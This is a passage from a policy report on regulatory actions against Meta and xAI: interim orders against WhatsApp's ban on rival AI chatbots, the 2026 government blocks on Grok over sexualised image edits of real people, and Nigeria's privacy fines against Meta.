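| Interim order | December 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
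| Timing against the ban of 15 January | Before | Three days before | 145 days after |
| Meta's next move | Fee of about €0.05 a message | Lawsuit, then a fee of $0.0625 a message | Fee, announced before the order |
| Authority's view of the fee | No public ruling by March 2026 | Breach of the order, April 2026 | Equivalent to the ban, June 2026 |

The Italian case helped CADE answer Meta's warning that chatbots would overload WhatsApp. CADE's investigators could point out that Italy had imposed a similar order weeks earlier without any report of damage. A few weeks in one country is thin evidence, but Meta had offered nothing better in reply.

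Gomes observed that Meta had responded to Italy's order by announcing a fee, and he warned in his March opinion that the fee might exclude rivals too. CADE dealt with it seven weeks later.

The Commission took longer partly because it had to give Meta formal objections and time to answer them. It sent its first objections in February. On 4 March, the day of CADE's ruling, Meta readmitted rival assistants in Europe for a fee. The Commission sent further objections in April, and its June decision treated the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The decision gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access.

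The Commission rarely imposes interim measures, and had last done so in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The law firm Steptoe explains that the EU treats them as a separate procedure, closely linked to the main investigation. They require signs of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, much as in Brazil. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the Commission had learned from earlier technology markets, where slow authorities had let dominant companies become impossible to challenge. She set June 2029 as the latest end date for the measures, while CADE set no such date.

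By the time of the June order, European users had spent nearly two months without rival assistants on WhatsApp, then three months in which those assistants had to pay a fee. Brazil's order was in force before the ban began, but Brazilian users also lost some protection, first because the court suspended the order and then because of the fee. CADE's advantage was therefore smaller than the dates of the two orders suggest.

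The penalties for disobeying the EU's order are potentially much larger. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the daily penalty could reach about $27 million, more than 500 times CADE's. Meta may have had less reason to test the limits of the order in Europe than in Brazil.

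Meta said it would appeal and called the decision "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now get free use of a service that European businesses pay for. This is Meta's best argument in any of the three cases. The orders help OpenAI as much as Luzia, although only Luzia plausibly needs the help. A regulator could design a fee that spared small companies, but that would be a new arrangement, and an interim order is supposed to restore an old one.

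The Commission published its full decision in October. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them and that the fee gave them meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission had left Italy out when it opened its investigation, to avoid duplicating the Italian case, so it is unclear whether AI assistants serving Italian users have free access or still have to pay.

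### Whether fraud or consumer law could have reached the same conduct

Neither Brazilian order depended on anyone being deceived. Fraud under Brazilian criminal law requires someone to gain at a victim's expense by misleading them, so it could not have applied to either of Meta's decisions. Meta published its privacy policy and its WhatsApp terms before applying them, and Lemos criticized the ANPD order on the grounds that Meta had been open.

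Consumer law would have covered part of the first case. Brazil's Consumer Protection Code gives people a right to clear information about a service and voids terms that let a supplier change a contract unilaterally after the customer has agreed. Both rules apply to a company that rewrites its privacy policy and hides the opt-out. The case could have been pursued by the national consumer authority, Senacon, or by state consumer agencies, all of which can fine companies and suspend services.

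Consumer law would have been a weaker tool than data-protection law in two respects. The Code protects people in their dealings with a supplier, so it does not easily cover someone who has no account but appears in another person's photograph, whereas data-protection law covers anyone whose data a company uses. Consumer law also has no specific test for training AI on old posts, while ANPD could ask whether Meta had a legal basis for doing so. The remedy might still have been much the same, because ANPD settled for better notices and an easier way to object, which a consumer authority could also have demanded.

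In November 2026, a Brazilian court ruling on a related complaint barred Meta from using journalistic content without authorisation. Meta's rules had also required people to accept this practice if they wanted to keep using its platforms, according to InfoMoney's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026). Courts, as well as regulators, can therefore act against terms that people must take or leave.

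The chatbot case would have been much harder to bring under consumer law. The complainants, Luzia and Zapia, were businesses rather than consumers. WhatsApp's users paid nothing, lost no money and could still download the assistants separately. A consumer authority could have argued that the ban reduced choice, but it would have struggled to order a company to carry its competitors' products. Competition law exists for that purpose, and it let CADE act on a risk before anyone had lost anything.

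CADE's power to issue the order came from competition law, but consumer arguments also helped it in court. Its lawyers told the judge that business freedom does not excuse conduct that harms consumers' digital rights, and she cited consumers' basic rights when she restored the order.

Meta might have strengthened its case by presenting its ban as a safety measure, since a chatbot inside a trusted messaging app could impersonate a bank or mislead the people who confide in it. It based its argument on server load instead. Gomes anticipated the issue and wrote that access to WhatsApp should not be a "blank check". He asked CADE's investigators to verify that chatbot companies obey other laws and to examine their ethical standards. A ministry such as MeitY, which framed usernames as a fraud problem, might have sided with Meta.

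Brazil's consumer authority has concentrated on conduct closer to its usual work. Senacon (2024) described a study of scam advertisements on Meta's platforms that exploited that year's floods in Rio Grande do Sul. The researchers collected advertisements by keyword and checked them by hand. They chose Meta largely because it lets outsiders search its advertisements by subject. Google's archive allowed searches only by advertiser, so a researcher would need to know the fraudster's registered name beforehand. Lemos's worry about transparency applies here too, since the researchers studied the company that was easiest to inspect.

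The boundaries between these bodies of law are becoming less important in Brazil. Senacon, ANPD and federal prosecutors acted together over the chatbot Grok in January 2026, and ANPD has since taken on duties beyond data protection. *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026) reports that by August ANPD had suspended livestreams on the chat platform Discord and was preparing to check whether other platforms and AI tools, including ChatGPT, followed the country's general internet law. ANPD may now be able to object to what an AI tool does, whereas in 2024 it could object to Meta's AI only through the data that went into it.

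## The blocks on Grok, January 2026

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. India, Brazil, the United Kingdom, the European Union and California also pursued the matter that month but did not block Grok. Unlike the disputes over messaging and payments, this one was directly about AI, and the feature was already available almost everywhere when the first government objected.

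### What Grok did

Grok has its own website and app, and xAI has built it into X, Musk's social network. Users on X could reply to someone's photograph and ask the Grok account to alter it. Grok posted the altered picture publicly in the same conversation, where the person in it and her followers could see it. From late December, users flooded the account with requests to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

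xAI had invited some of this. It launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for sexual content, as C-Level Folha's *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026) recounted. X's own rules, meanwhile, banned sexual images made without consent and realistic sexual depictions of minors, including computer-generated ones.

### Estimates of scale

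AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those showed people presenting as women, according to Computer Weekly (2026). That is about 43% of all the images. The New York Times examined more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two shares are close despite the different samples, which makes the 1.8 million estimate fairly credible.

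The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated a higher figure of about 3 million sexualised images. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH counted images of men and children, which explains part of the gap. It did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures Grok made from text alone.

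The CCDH's estimate for children is 23,000 images, based on only about 100 images in its sample. Chance alone could move the estimate by a fifth in either direction, and software can easily misjudge the age of a person in a synthetic picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In November The New York Times put the number at 65 or more, probably counting only images that someone had identified individually. The true number must lie between the two, but nobody seems to have established it.

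### The first six weeks

| Date | Authorities | X and xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | India's MeitY gives X 72 hours to report on Grok, and later extends this to 7 January | |
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications commission, MCMC, sends a first notice to X and xAI | |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asks X to explain itself by 9 January | |
| 7 January | Indonesia's communications ministry takes up the case | |
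| 8 January | MCMC sends a second notice | |
| 9 January | | X replies to Ofcom and limits some image editing to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | Indian press reports X's assurances to MeitY |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Hours later, X bans some edits worldwide |
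| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 20 January | Three Brazilian authorities send X a joint recommendation | |
| 21 January | The Philippines says it will restore access | xAI promises to disable image manipulation |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia restores access on conditions | |
| 3 February | The UK's data-protection regulator opens an investigation | |
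| 11 February | Brazil's authorities reject X's measures and issue orders | |

India acted three days before Ofcom, which describes itself as one of the first regulators in the world to act. MeitY's notice went to X's chief compliance officer, as the WhatsApp notice did six months later. The ministry demanded a "technical, procedural and governance-level" review of Grok, according to Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026), and threatened X with the loss of safe harbour. It also listed criminal laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse that could apply, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content*.

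By 11 January X had removed the content MeitY had flagged, deleted 600 accounts and promised stronger safeguards, according to Storyboard18 (2026). MeitY does not seem to have carried out its threat, and a month later it finalised its AI-labelling rules.

### What X restricted, and where

| Date | Restriction | Where it applied | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get edits by replying publicly to Grok | Everywhere | Editing on X's desktop site, by a long press in X's app, and in the separate Grok app |
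| 14 January | The Grok account would not edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Everywhere | The separate Grok app |
| 14 January | No user could generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal | Countries with no such law, and the separate Grok app |

The first restriction achieved little. Free users lost one route to the feature but kept others (TechSpot, 2026). Subscribers have to give payment details, so xAI could argue that the change discouraged anonymous abuse, but X was also now charging for the feature that regulators objected to.

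X announced the other two restrictions, one on editing images and one on generating them, together on 14 January. "Editing" means altering a photograph that the user supplies. "Generating" includes making a new picture of a real person, such as a celebrity, without a supplied photograph. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that X banned the edits in every jurisdiction but banned generation only where the law does. Someone in a country without such a law could still ask for a new image of a named actress in her underwear.

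Geoblocking content only where it is illegal also leaves X to decide what each country's law prohibits. X does not seem to have published a list of the countries covered, though the UK is one. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime there, and creating one became a crime on 6 February.

### The three blocks

Indonesia was the first to block Grok and kept its block longest. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that bars online services from carrying or facilitating prohibited content. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of digital supervision, said Grok had no effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026) reports that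 the government also warned the ban could become permanent.

Indonesia restored access to Grok after 22 days, when X committed in writing to concrete steps against misuse. Sabar called the return conditional and said the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations, according to AFP. He described X's measures as "layered" and promised continuous checks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

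Malaysia's block is the most clearly documented. MCMC asked X and xAI twice for stronger safeguards, and blocked Grok on 11 January after deciding that the companies had done too little. It described the images as obscene, indecent and grossly offensive, terms from the country's 1998 communications law. Ministry and MCMC officials met X's representatives on 21 January, and MCMC lifted the block two days later because X had confirmed that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). In its statement, MCMC did not mention testing the safeguards itself. It had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, but no outcome seems to be public.

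The Philippine block is the hardest to explain, because it came two days after X's worldwide ban on edits. The telecommunications regulator cut Grok off within 24 hours of a government request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026). The government described an assessment by several agencies but does not seem to have published a detailed legal basis. It needed a strong legal basis because in 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down the clause of the cybercrime law that let the justice department block data without a court order. A 2022 law against online child abuse supports blocking illegal images, but it less clearly supports blocking a whole chatbot.

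xAI made its largest promise there. It told the country's cybercrime centre that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", as quoted in Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), and that it would exclude all pornography. The centre announced on 21 January that it would lift the ban, before the formal meeting meant to settle the terms. Two days later the communications department confirmed that Grok was back and described something weaker, "tighter limits on prompts involving real individuals", according to Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026). Either xAI withdrew part of its promise within two days, or the cybercrime centre had overstated it.

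#### What a block could reach

All three governments blocked Grok's website and app but left X running, so Grok could still reply to users inside X. The public posts that caused the outcry had come from there. After Malaysia's block, the Grok account on X reportedly still answered users in the country, and users could still reach the website through a virtual private network.

A block also stops residents from using a tool but doesn't protect them from people who use it elsewhere. Sabar was worried about photographs of Indonesians, which anyone abroad could still have given to Grok. Only a change xAI made for users everywhere would have protected them. The blocks therefore made sense mainly as pressure on xAI, and the governments used them roughly that way, restoring access once the company had made commitments.

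The blocks did reach the separate Grok app, where British law did not let the regulator investigate the creation of illegal images. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites, and Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate. Ofcom can ask a court to make providers block a site, but the law sets a high bar and Ofcom said it would not do this routinely.

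### Brazil's tests

ANPD (2026) recorded in a technical note that it ran its own repeated tests of Grok while complaints were still coming in from a consumer institute, a children's-rights group and the president's communications office. It found that the measures X had announced did not stop the abuse.

On 20 January, ANPD, Senacon and federal prosecutors (MPF) sent X a joint recommendation. It asked X to stop the images immediately, in every version and subscription tier of Grok, and to set up a procedure within 30 days to find and delete the images already on X. Press reports mistakenly said X had 30 days to stop the images.

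MPF, Senacon and ANPD also argued that the law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts did not protect X. They considered X a co-author because its own tool makes the picture, even though a user writes the prompt. India's MeitY threatened to take away X's safe harbour, whereas the Brazilian authorities doubted that it had ever covered Grok's images. If they are right, a company that runs a chatbot inside a social network is liable for what the chatbot posts, and no regulator has to remove its protection first. No court seems to have ruled on the point in this case.

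Their consumer-law argument was that tolerating sexual images made without consent could amount to misleading advertising, because X told users that it banned such images.

X replied with a description of its measures. On 11 February the authorities found that X had supplied no technical evidence that the measures worked and that preliminary tests still produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). ANPD and Senacon then ordered X to fix Grok at once and to document the fix within five business days. The prosecutors required monthly reports.

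Grok had returned to Indonesia, on X's written commitment, only ten days before the Brazilian finding. Grok may have behaved differently in the two countries, since xAI had promised to adapt it for the Philippines and might have done so elsewhere. More likely, the Brazilian authorities checked more thoroughly. Sending the same prompts from accounts in Jakarta, Manila and São Paulo on the same day could have settled this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

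### Who caused the change

X introduced the restriction on 9 January, before any government had blocked Grok, so the blocks cannot explain it. X's answer to Ofcom was due that day, and India and Malaysia had already written to the company. All three may have contributed, as may two weeks of public anger.

X announced restrictions on Grok's image edits on 14 January, a few days after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and a few hours after California opened its own. Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content* emphasises the California investigation. California is xAI's home state, so its attorney general was a serious opponent. But if X had been responding only to California, it would have had to plan the change, write it and agree the wording in an afternoon. Work on the change had probably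 begun earlier, though California may have hastened the announcement.

X's announcement of 14 January credits no government. Its only reference to any state is to places "where it's illegal", a phrase quoted by DW that could apply equally to the UK, Indonesia and Malaysia. xAI had earlier answered the press with "legacy media lies", as Kurtenbach (2026) noted in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

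Legal exposure must have shaped X's decision to make generation depend on national law, because a company that only wanted to calm its users would have had no reason to do so. The ban on edits is harder to attribute because X applied it even where no law required it, and commercial embarrassment could explain it as well as pressure from regulators could.

The three Asian governments can claim most credit for the meeting in Kuala Lumpur, the letter to Jakarta and the promises to Manila, each of which followed a block and was directed at the government that had imposed it. These commitments were worth less than they appeared, because X had already announced its main restrictions and the governments published no evidence that they had obtained more. Indonesia and Malaysia probably added to the pressure that produced the restrictions of 14 January, but the dates alone do not prove that X would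 have acted differently without them.

### Whether the restrictions held

The fix did not work immediately. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports on 15 January suggesting that the Grok account was still undressing people, and Engadget reported a week later that the separate app still did so. Early in the year Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when the user said that the subject had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) restated this finding in October. Together with the Brazilian tests, these reports make it fairly clear that the January restrictions failed to block some of these images for weeks. No comparable public test seems to exist for the autumn, so Grok may behave better now.

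The slower regulators have not finished. Ofcom's inquiry was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had made no finding, and had dropped the child-protection duties from the case for now to concentrate on illegal content. It did get X to close a gap that let unverified accounts see pornography, but said the gap had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

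The European Commission had reached no outcome by 3 December either. Vergnolle notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok. She argues that the Commission should say plainly that these reports must cover integrated tools. That seems right, because a report that omits the riskiest feature does little to help a regulator prevent harm before launch. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week, but it will matter more for future products than for Grok.

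Indonesia does not seem to have suspended Grok again. Brazil's ANPD has begun monitoring how AI apps and app stores are preparing for duties under a 2026 decree, and in late November it was working with the justice ministry and the federal police to check platforms' safeguards against AI-made child abuse images, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026). None of the authorities that acted in January seems to have fined X or xAI over the images.

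xAI has meanwhile gone to court itself. In July it sued a Grok user over sexual deepfakes of minors, which Souza (2026), in *xAI de Musk processa usuário do Grok por criar 'deepfakes' sexuais*, described as a first for an AI company. The same month it sued Minnesota over a state law aimed at tools that make such images, according to Magalhães (2026), in *IA de Elon Musk processa estado dos EUA para continuar gerando nudes*. So xAI accepted Indonesia's and Malaysia's conditions within three weeks but contested a law in its own country. A lawsuit is an easier choice when the product stays available while the court decides, and a block had removed that option in Asia.

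On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X, under their consumer-protection laws. They are seeking damages, arguing that the company promoted Grok Imagine while it was behind its rivals in AI and failed to prevent the tool's misuse. X replied that the people who made the images had deliberately broken its terms of service. It had also held users responsible in January, when it warned that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

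## Nigeria's consumer-protection fine on Meta

In July 2024 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) fined Meta $220 million over the privacy terms WhatsApp had introduced in 2021. India's competition authority penalised Meta over the same terms four months later. Meta lost its first appeal in Nigeria in April 2025 and then warned that it might shut down Facebook and Instagram there. It has not done so, and neither side seems to have announced a payment. In September 2026 they were negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

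The case was about messaging and advertising data, not AI, but it tests how much a consumer authority can get from Meta in a smaller market. Nigeria's data-protection commission, the NDPC, counted more than 60 million Nigerians whose data Meta processes, a group about an eighth the size of WhatsApp's audience in India.

### Nigerian and European terms

The FCCPC took up the case in May 2021, the month the terms took effect, and investigated jointly with the NDPC. Their *Investigative Report* (2023) compares the European privacy policy with the Nigerian one. Europeans could withdraw consent in the app's settings and object to the use of their data for direct marketing, while Nigerians had to delete their accounts to withdraw consent. The report also notes that the word "consent" appeared ten times in the European policy and once in the Nigerian one. This is weaker evidence, since a policy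 can mention consent often and still offer little of it.

Nigerians could not easily make this comparison because Meta had blocked access to the European policy from Nigeria. The FCCPC needed outside help to get a copy.

Meta replied that a separate company, WhatsApp Ireland, serves Europe, and that the policies differed because the legal environments did. The investigators rejected this because Nigeria's 2019 data-protection regulation closely follows European law on consent. They were right that the rules were similar, but enforcement was very different. European regulators could fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while Nigeria had no data-protection statute until 2023. Meta seems to have given people the rights that regulators were likely to enforce.

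The FCCPC could treat the difference as unfair dealing under consumer law. Nigeria's 2018 competition and consumer act bars suppliers from using undue pressure or making customers waive rights on unfair terms. It covers anyone who supplies services into Nigeria, even companies with no office there.

The evidence that WhatsApp pressured users came from how it had collected their acceptances. According to the investigators, people who did not accept saw the request more and more often, until the arrow for dismissing it disappeared and they could no longer read or answer messages. In May 2021 WhatsApp said it had no plans to restrict accounts this way, which is consistent with the investigators' account only if it restricted some Nigerian accounts before it changed course.

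The FCCPC also found that Meta had misled it. When the FCCPC asked for Meta's 2019 policy, Meta supplied a version without the clause on the 2016 opt-out from data sharing. An internet archive showed the clause still in place on 12 January 2021 and gone by 16 January. Meta admitted the change and called it insubstantial because the opt-out had long since closed, but that does not explain why it gave investigators the edited text as the original.

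The investigators found that WhatsApp dominated "contact-based" messaging. In their survey, 72% of respondents said they would not consider switching apps. Meta wanted the market to include TikTok, Zoom and others, which would have made WhatsApp's share much smaller, but few people would use TikTok for everyday messages to relatives.

### The order

The case took 38 months. The investigators' chronology has no dated step between Meta's written submission of April 2022 and a market study in May 2023. The terms stayed in force throughout, whereas Brazil's data-protection authority suspended Meta's AI-training policy within six days. In April 2024 Meta offered remedies, which the FCCPC judged inadequate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fined $220 Million by Nigeria for WhatsApp Data Sharing* (2024).

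The FCCPC issued its final order on 18 July 2024. George Etomi & Partners' *The Cost Of Consent A Turning Point For Privacy In Nigeria* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes it required:

- Meta had to stop sharing WhatsApp data with other Facebook companies and third parties unless users gave voluntary, informed consent.
- It had to bring its privacy policies into line with Nigerian law and write them in simple language.
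- It had to restore the 2016 model of data sharing and stop relying on "legitimate interest", the legal basis Meta also cited in Brazil.

The last demand is odd in two ways. The law firm calls the 2016 model an opt-in, but WhatsApp offered only the 30-day opt-out that year. And Nigeria's 2023 data-protection act accepts legitimate interest as a basis for processing data, so the FCCPC was asking for more than the statute generally requires.

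The investigators had gone further, recommending an opt-in screen that both commissions would have to approve before Meta could use it. That amounts to pre-launch approval for one part of an app. The law firm does not list this condition among the final order's requirements.

Adamu Abdullahi, then the FCCPC's acting head, said Nigerians joining WhatsApp were shown a statement that they had agreed to share their data, while people elsewhere could say yes or no, according to Quick News Africa's *$200m fine on Meta, WhatsApp, based on discriminatory practices*. TechCabal's *FCCPC probe found WhatsApp threatened to delete user accounts, collected excessive data* reported scepticism among Nigerians who regard such fines as shakedowns.

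### The appeal and the exit threat

On 25 April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upheld the fine and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. FCCPC (2025) reported that the tribunal set aside only one part of the order, Order 7, for lack of sufficient legal basis. The FCCPC did not explain in its statement what Order 7 had required.

Two of the rulings could matter beyond this case. The tribunal held that the FCCPC may enforce consumer law even in industries that have their own regulator, so a company cannot avoid the FCCPC by arguing that the matter belongs to the data-protection commission. It also found that Meta had received a fair hearing. The FCCPC's years of letters and meetings were too slow to stop the 2021 terms, but they probably helped its order survive.

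Meta had 60 days to pay and until 1 July 2025 to file a letter confirming its compliance, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Within days, the press found that Meta had warned in court papers that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. Semafor noted that the warning did not mention WhatsApp, the app whose terms had led to the fine.

The omission makes sense if Meta was worried mainly about a different regulator, the NDPC. In February 2025 the NDPC had ordered Meta to get express consent for behavioural advertising, which selects ads using people's past activity, and to stop moving Nigerians' data abroad without approval. Those orders directly threatened the business model of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has no data centre in Nigeria. WhatsApp had already hinted at leaving in 2024, after the FCCPC's order, and Tech Africa News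 carried a response that called the hint a strategic manoeuvre.

The fine was also large relative to the market. It came to about $3.70 for each of the 60 million Nigerians the NDPC counted, while India's penalty came to about five cents per Indian WhatsApp user. That made Meta's threat to leave more believable in Nigeria, although leaving would have meant permanently giving up the audience to avoid a fine of less than a day's worldwide revenue.

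The FCCPC replied that leaving Nigeria would not free Meta from liability. According to ICIR's *Quitting Nigeria does not absolve you of liability, FCCPC tells Meta*, the commission named Texas, the European Union, India and other places that had penalised Meta without facing such "blackmail", and said of Meta's conduct there, "They obeyed." This claim was wrong about India, where Meta had appealed and won a suspension of the advertising ban.

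Digital-rights groups also sided with the regulator. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025) urged Meta to comply and argued that withdrawing its services would attack the freedom of expression of millions of people.

Techpoint Africa's *Meta and FCCPC continue tussle* reported that two months after the deadline, all three apps were still running and the FCCPC had no update to share. The article suggested that the FCCPC might press the government to suspend Meta's services. This was plausible, since Nigeria had suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, but a suspension would have had the same effect as Meta carrying out its threat.

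### The data-protection commission's retreat

The NDPC opened its own investigation of Meta in September 2023. On 18 February 2025, it imposed a $32.8 million fee and ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy. Meta sued, arguing that it had not received a fair hearing.

The NDPC and Meta announced on 3 October 2025 that they had agreed to settle. Meta did not pay the $32.8 million, although Africanews' *Meta agrees to $32.8 million data privacy settlement with Nigeria* (2025) gave the impression that it would. The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies of the agreement and of the 3 November court judgment adopting it, and its story was republished as allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). The NDPC set aside all its orders and promised not to bring new proceedings over the same matters.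 Meta admitted nothing, paid the NDPC's lawyers and undertook to use its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection.

Most of what Meta promised in the agreement was already required by law. The duty to get express consent for behavioural advertising was replaced with a promise to rely on "an appropriate lawful basis", which leaves Meta free to argue that it has one. The agreement also replaced the ban on sending data abroad without approval with a reference to safeguards, and dropped the demand that Nigerians get the same opportunities on Meta's platforms as Europeans and Americans.

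An NDPC spokesman defended the deal by saying the commission aimed "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". Meta's threat to leave Nigeria may have influenced the NDPC, since it gave up the orders that would have been hardest for Facebook and Instagram to obey. The NDPC may also have expected to lose in court. In June 2026 a federal judge struck down a 60 billion naira penalty that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026). One of the grounds was the lack of a fair hearing, which Meta had also alleged against the NDPC.

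The settlement produced one visible result, a two-year programme that the NDPC launched with Meta's support in June 2026, covering public awareness, research and training for data-protection officers (allAfrica, *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement*, 2026). The announcement does not give a budget.

### Private lawsuits

The NDPC's promise did not bind anyone else, and in January 2026 a rights group and five Facebook and Instagram users sued Meta in Lagos over much the same conduct. On 25 September the judge ruled that accepting Meta's terms of service does not make advertising profiles a contractual necessity, and that Meta had sent the users' data abroad without authority (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The plaintiffs had asked for $200 million and won $100,000.

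The judge also gave Meta eight weeks to bring its Nigerian data operations into full compliance with the 2023 act and to confirm this in a sworn affidavit. The NDPC had traded away similar requirements. The deadline was 20 November, and it is unclear whether Meta filed the affidavit or appealed.

Another court, in Delta State, dismissed a $25 million privacy suit against Meta the same month. The judge held that the user had not proved that Meta violated her privacy or processed her data unlawfully (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). Both rulings come from trial courts, so neither settles the law for other Nigerians.

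### What Meta has paid and changed

The three regulators fined Meta about $290 million in total. National Daily's *Meta threatens to shut access to Facebook, Instagram in Nigeria over $290m fines* breaks the total down by agency.

| Regulator | Subject | Penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCCPC | WhatsApp's privacy terms | $220 million | Upheld in April 2025; settlement talks reported in September 2026 |
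| NDPC | Advertising profiles and data transfers | $32.8 million | Written off in November 2025 |
| Advertising regulator | Advertisements | $37.5 million | Struck down in June 2026 |

No regulator is known to have collected any of this money. If the FCCPC settles, it will probably accept less than $220 million, because Meta would have little reason to negotiate if it had to pay the full amount.

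There is no sign of new terms either. Premium Times asked Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data-protection lawyer, what had changed after the NDPC's settlement. Ndatse saw no privacy policy or consent screen made for Nigeria, and thought Nigerians' existing controls came from a global system shaped by stricter places such as Europe. This is one lawyer's view from April 2026, but a Nigerian opt-in screen would be easy to notice, and nobody seems to have reported one. The FCCPC's order formally found that Meta treated Nigerians unfairly, but it has so far given them no new controls in the app.

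The finding may still be useful to others. The tribunal has confirmed that Nigerian consumer law covers privacy terms, so the FCCPC could act faster the next time it challenges such terms. A settlement could weaken that effect if it set aside the order, as the NDPC's settlement did.

### Meta AI in Nigeria

Meta AI became available in Nigeria in April 2024, during the FCCPC's investigation and three months before the fine. No source shows that any of the Nigerian cases delayed the assistant, changed it or limited the data it uses. The NDPC's demand for an assessment of Meta's algorithms came closest to doing so, but the settlement did not include it. The NDPC's new programme covers AI only as a topic for research and policy.

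It is unclear whether the FCCPC's order could apply to Meta AI. Messages to the assistant inside WhatsApp go to Meta, unlike encrypted private chats, so the FCCPC could argue that Meta needs consent before using them for other purposes. Meta would answer that the user chose to write to its assistant. This matters in practice because in October 2025 Meta announced that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to select advertisements. It initially exempted the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but not Nigeria.

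## Why companies complied, resisted or waited

Companies responded to regulators in very different ways across the twelve main disputes in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Southeast Asia.

| Dispute | Power used | Time from order to effect | Company's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp forwarding, India, 2018 | Ministry letters threatening legal action | 16 days | Chose its own remedy | Five-chat limit, later worldwide |
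| WhatsApp payments, India, 2018 | Approval by the payment network | Immediate, since WhatsApp could not expand without approval | Moved its data and waited | Approval after 33 months, user limit until end of 2024 |
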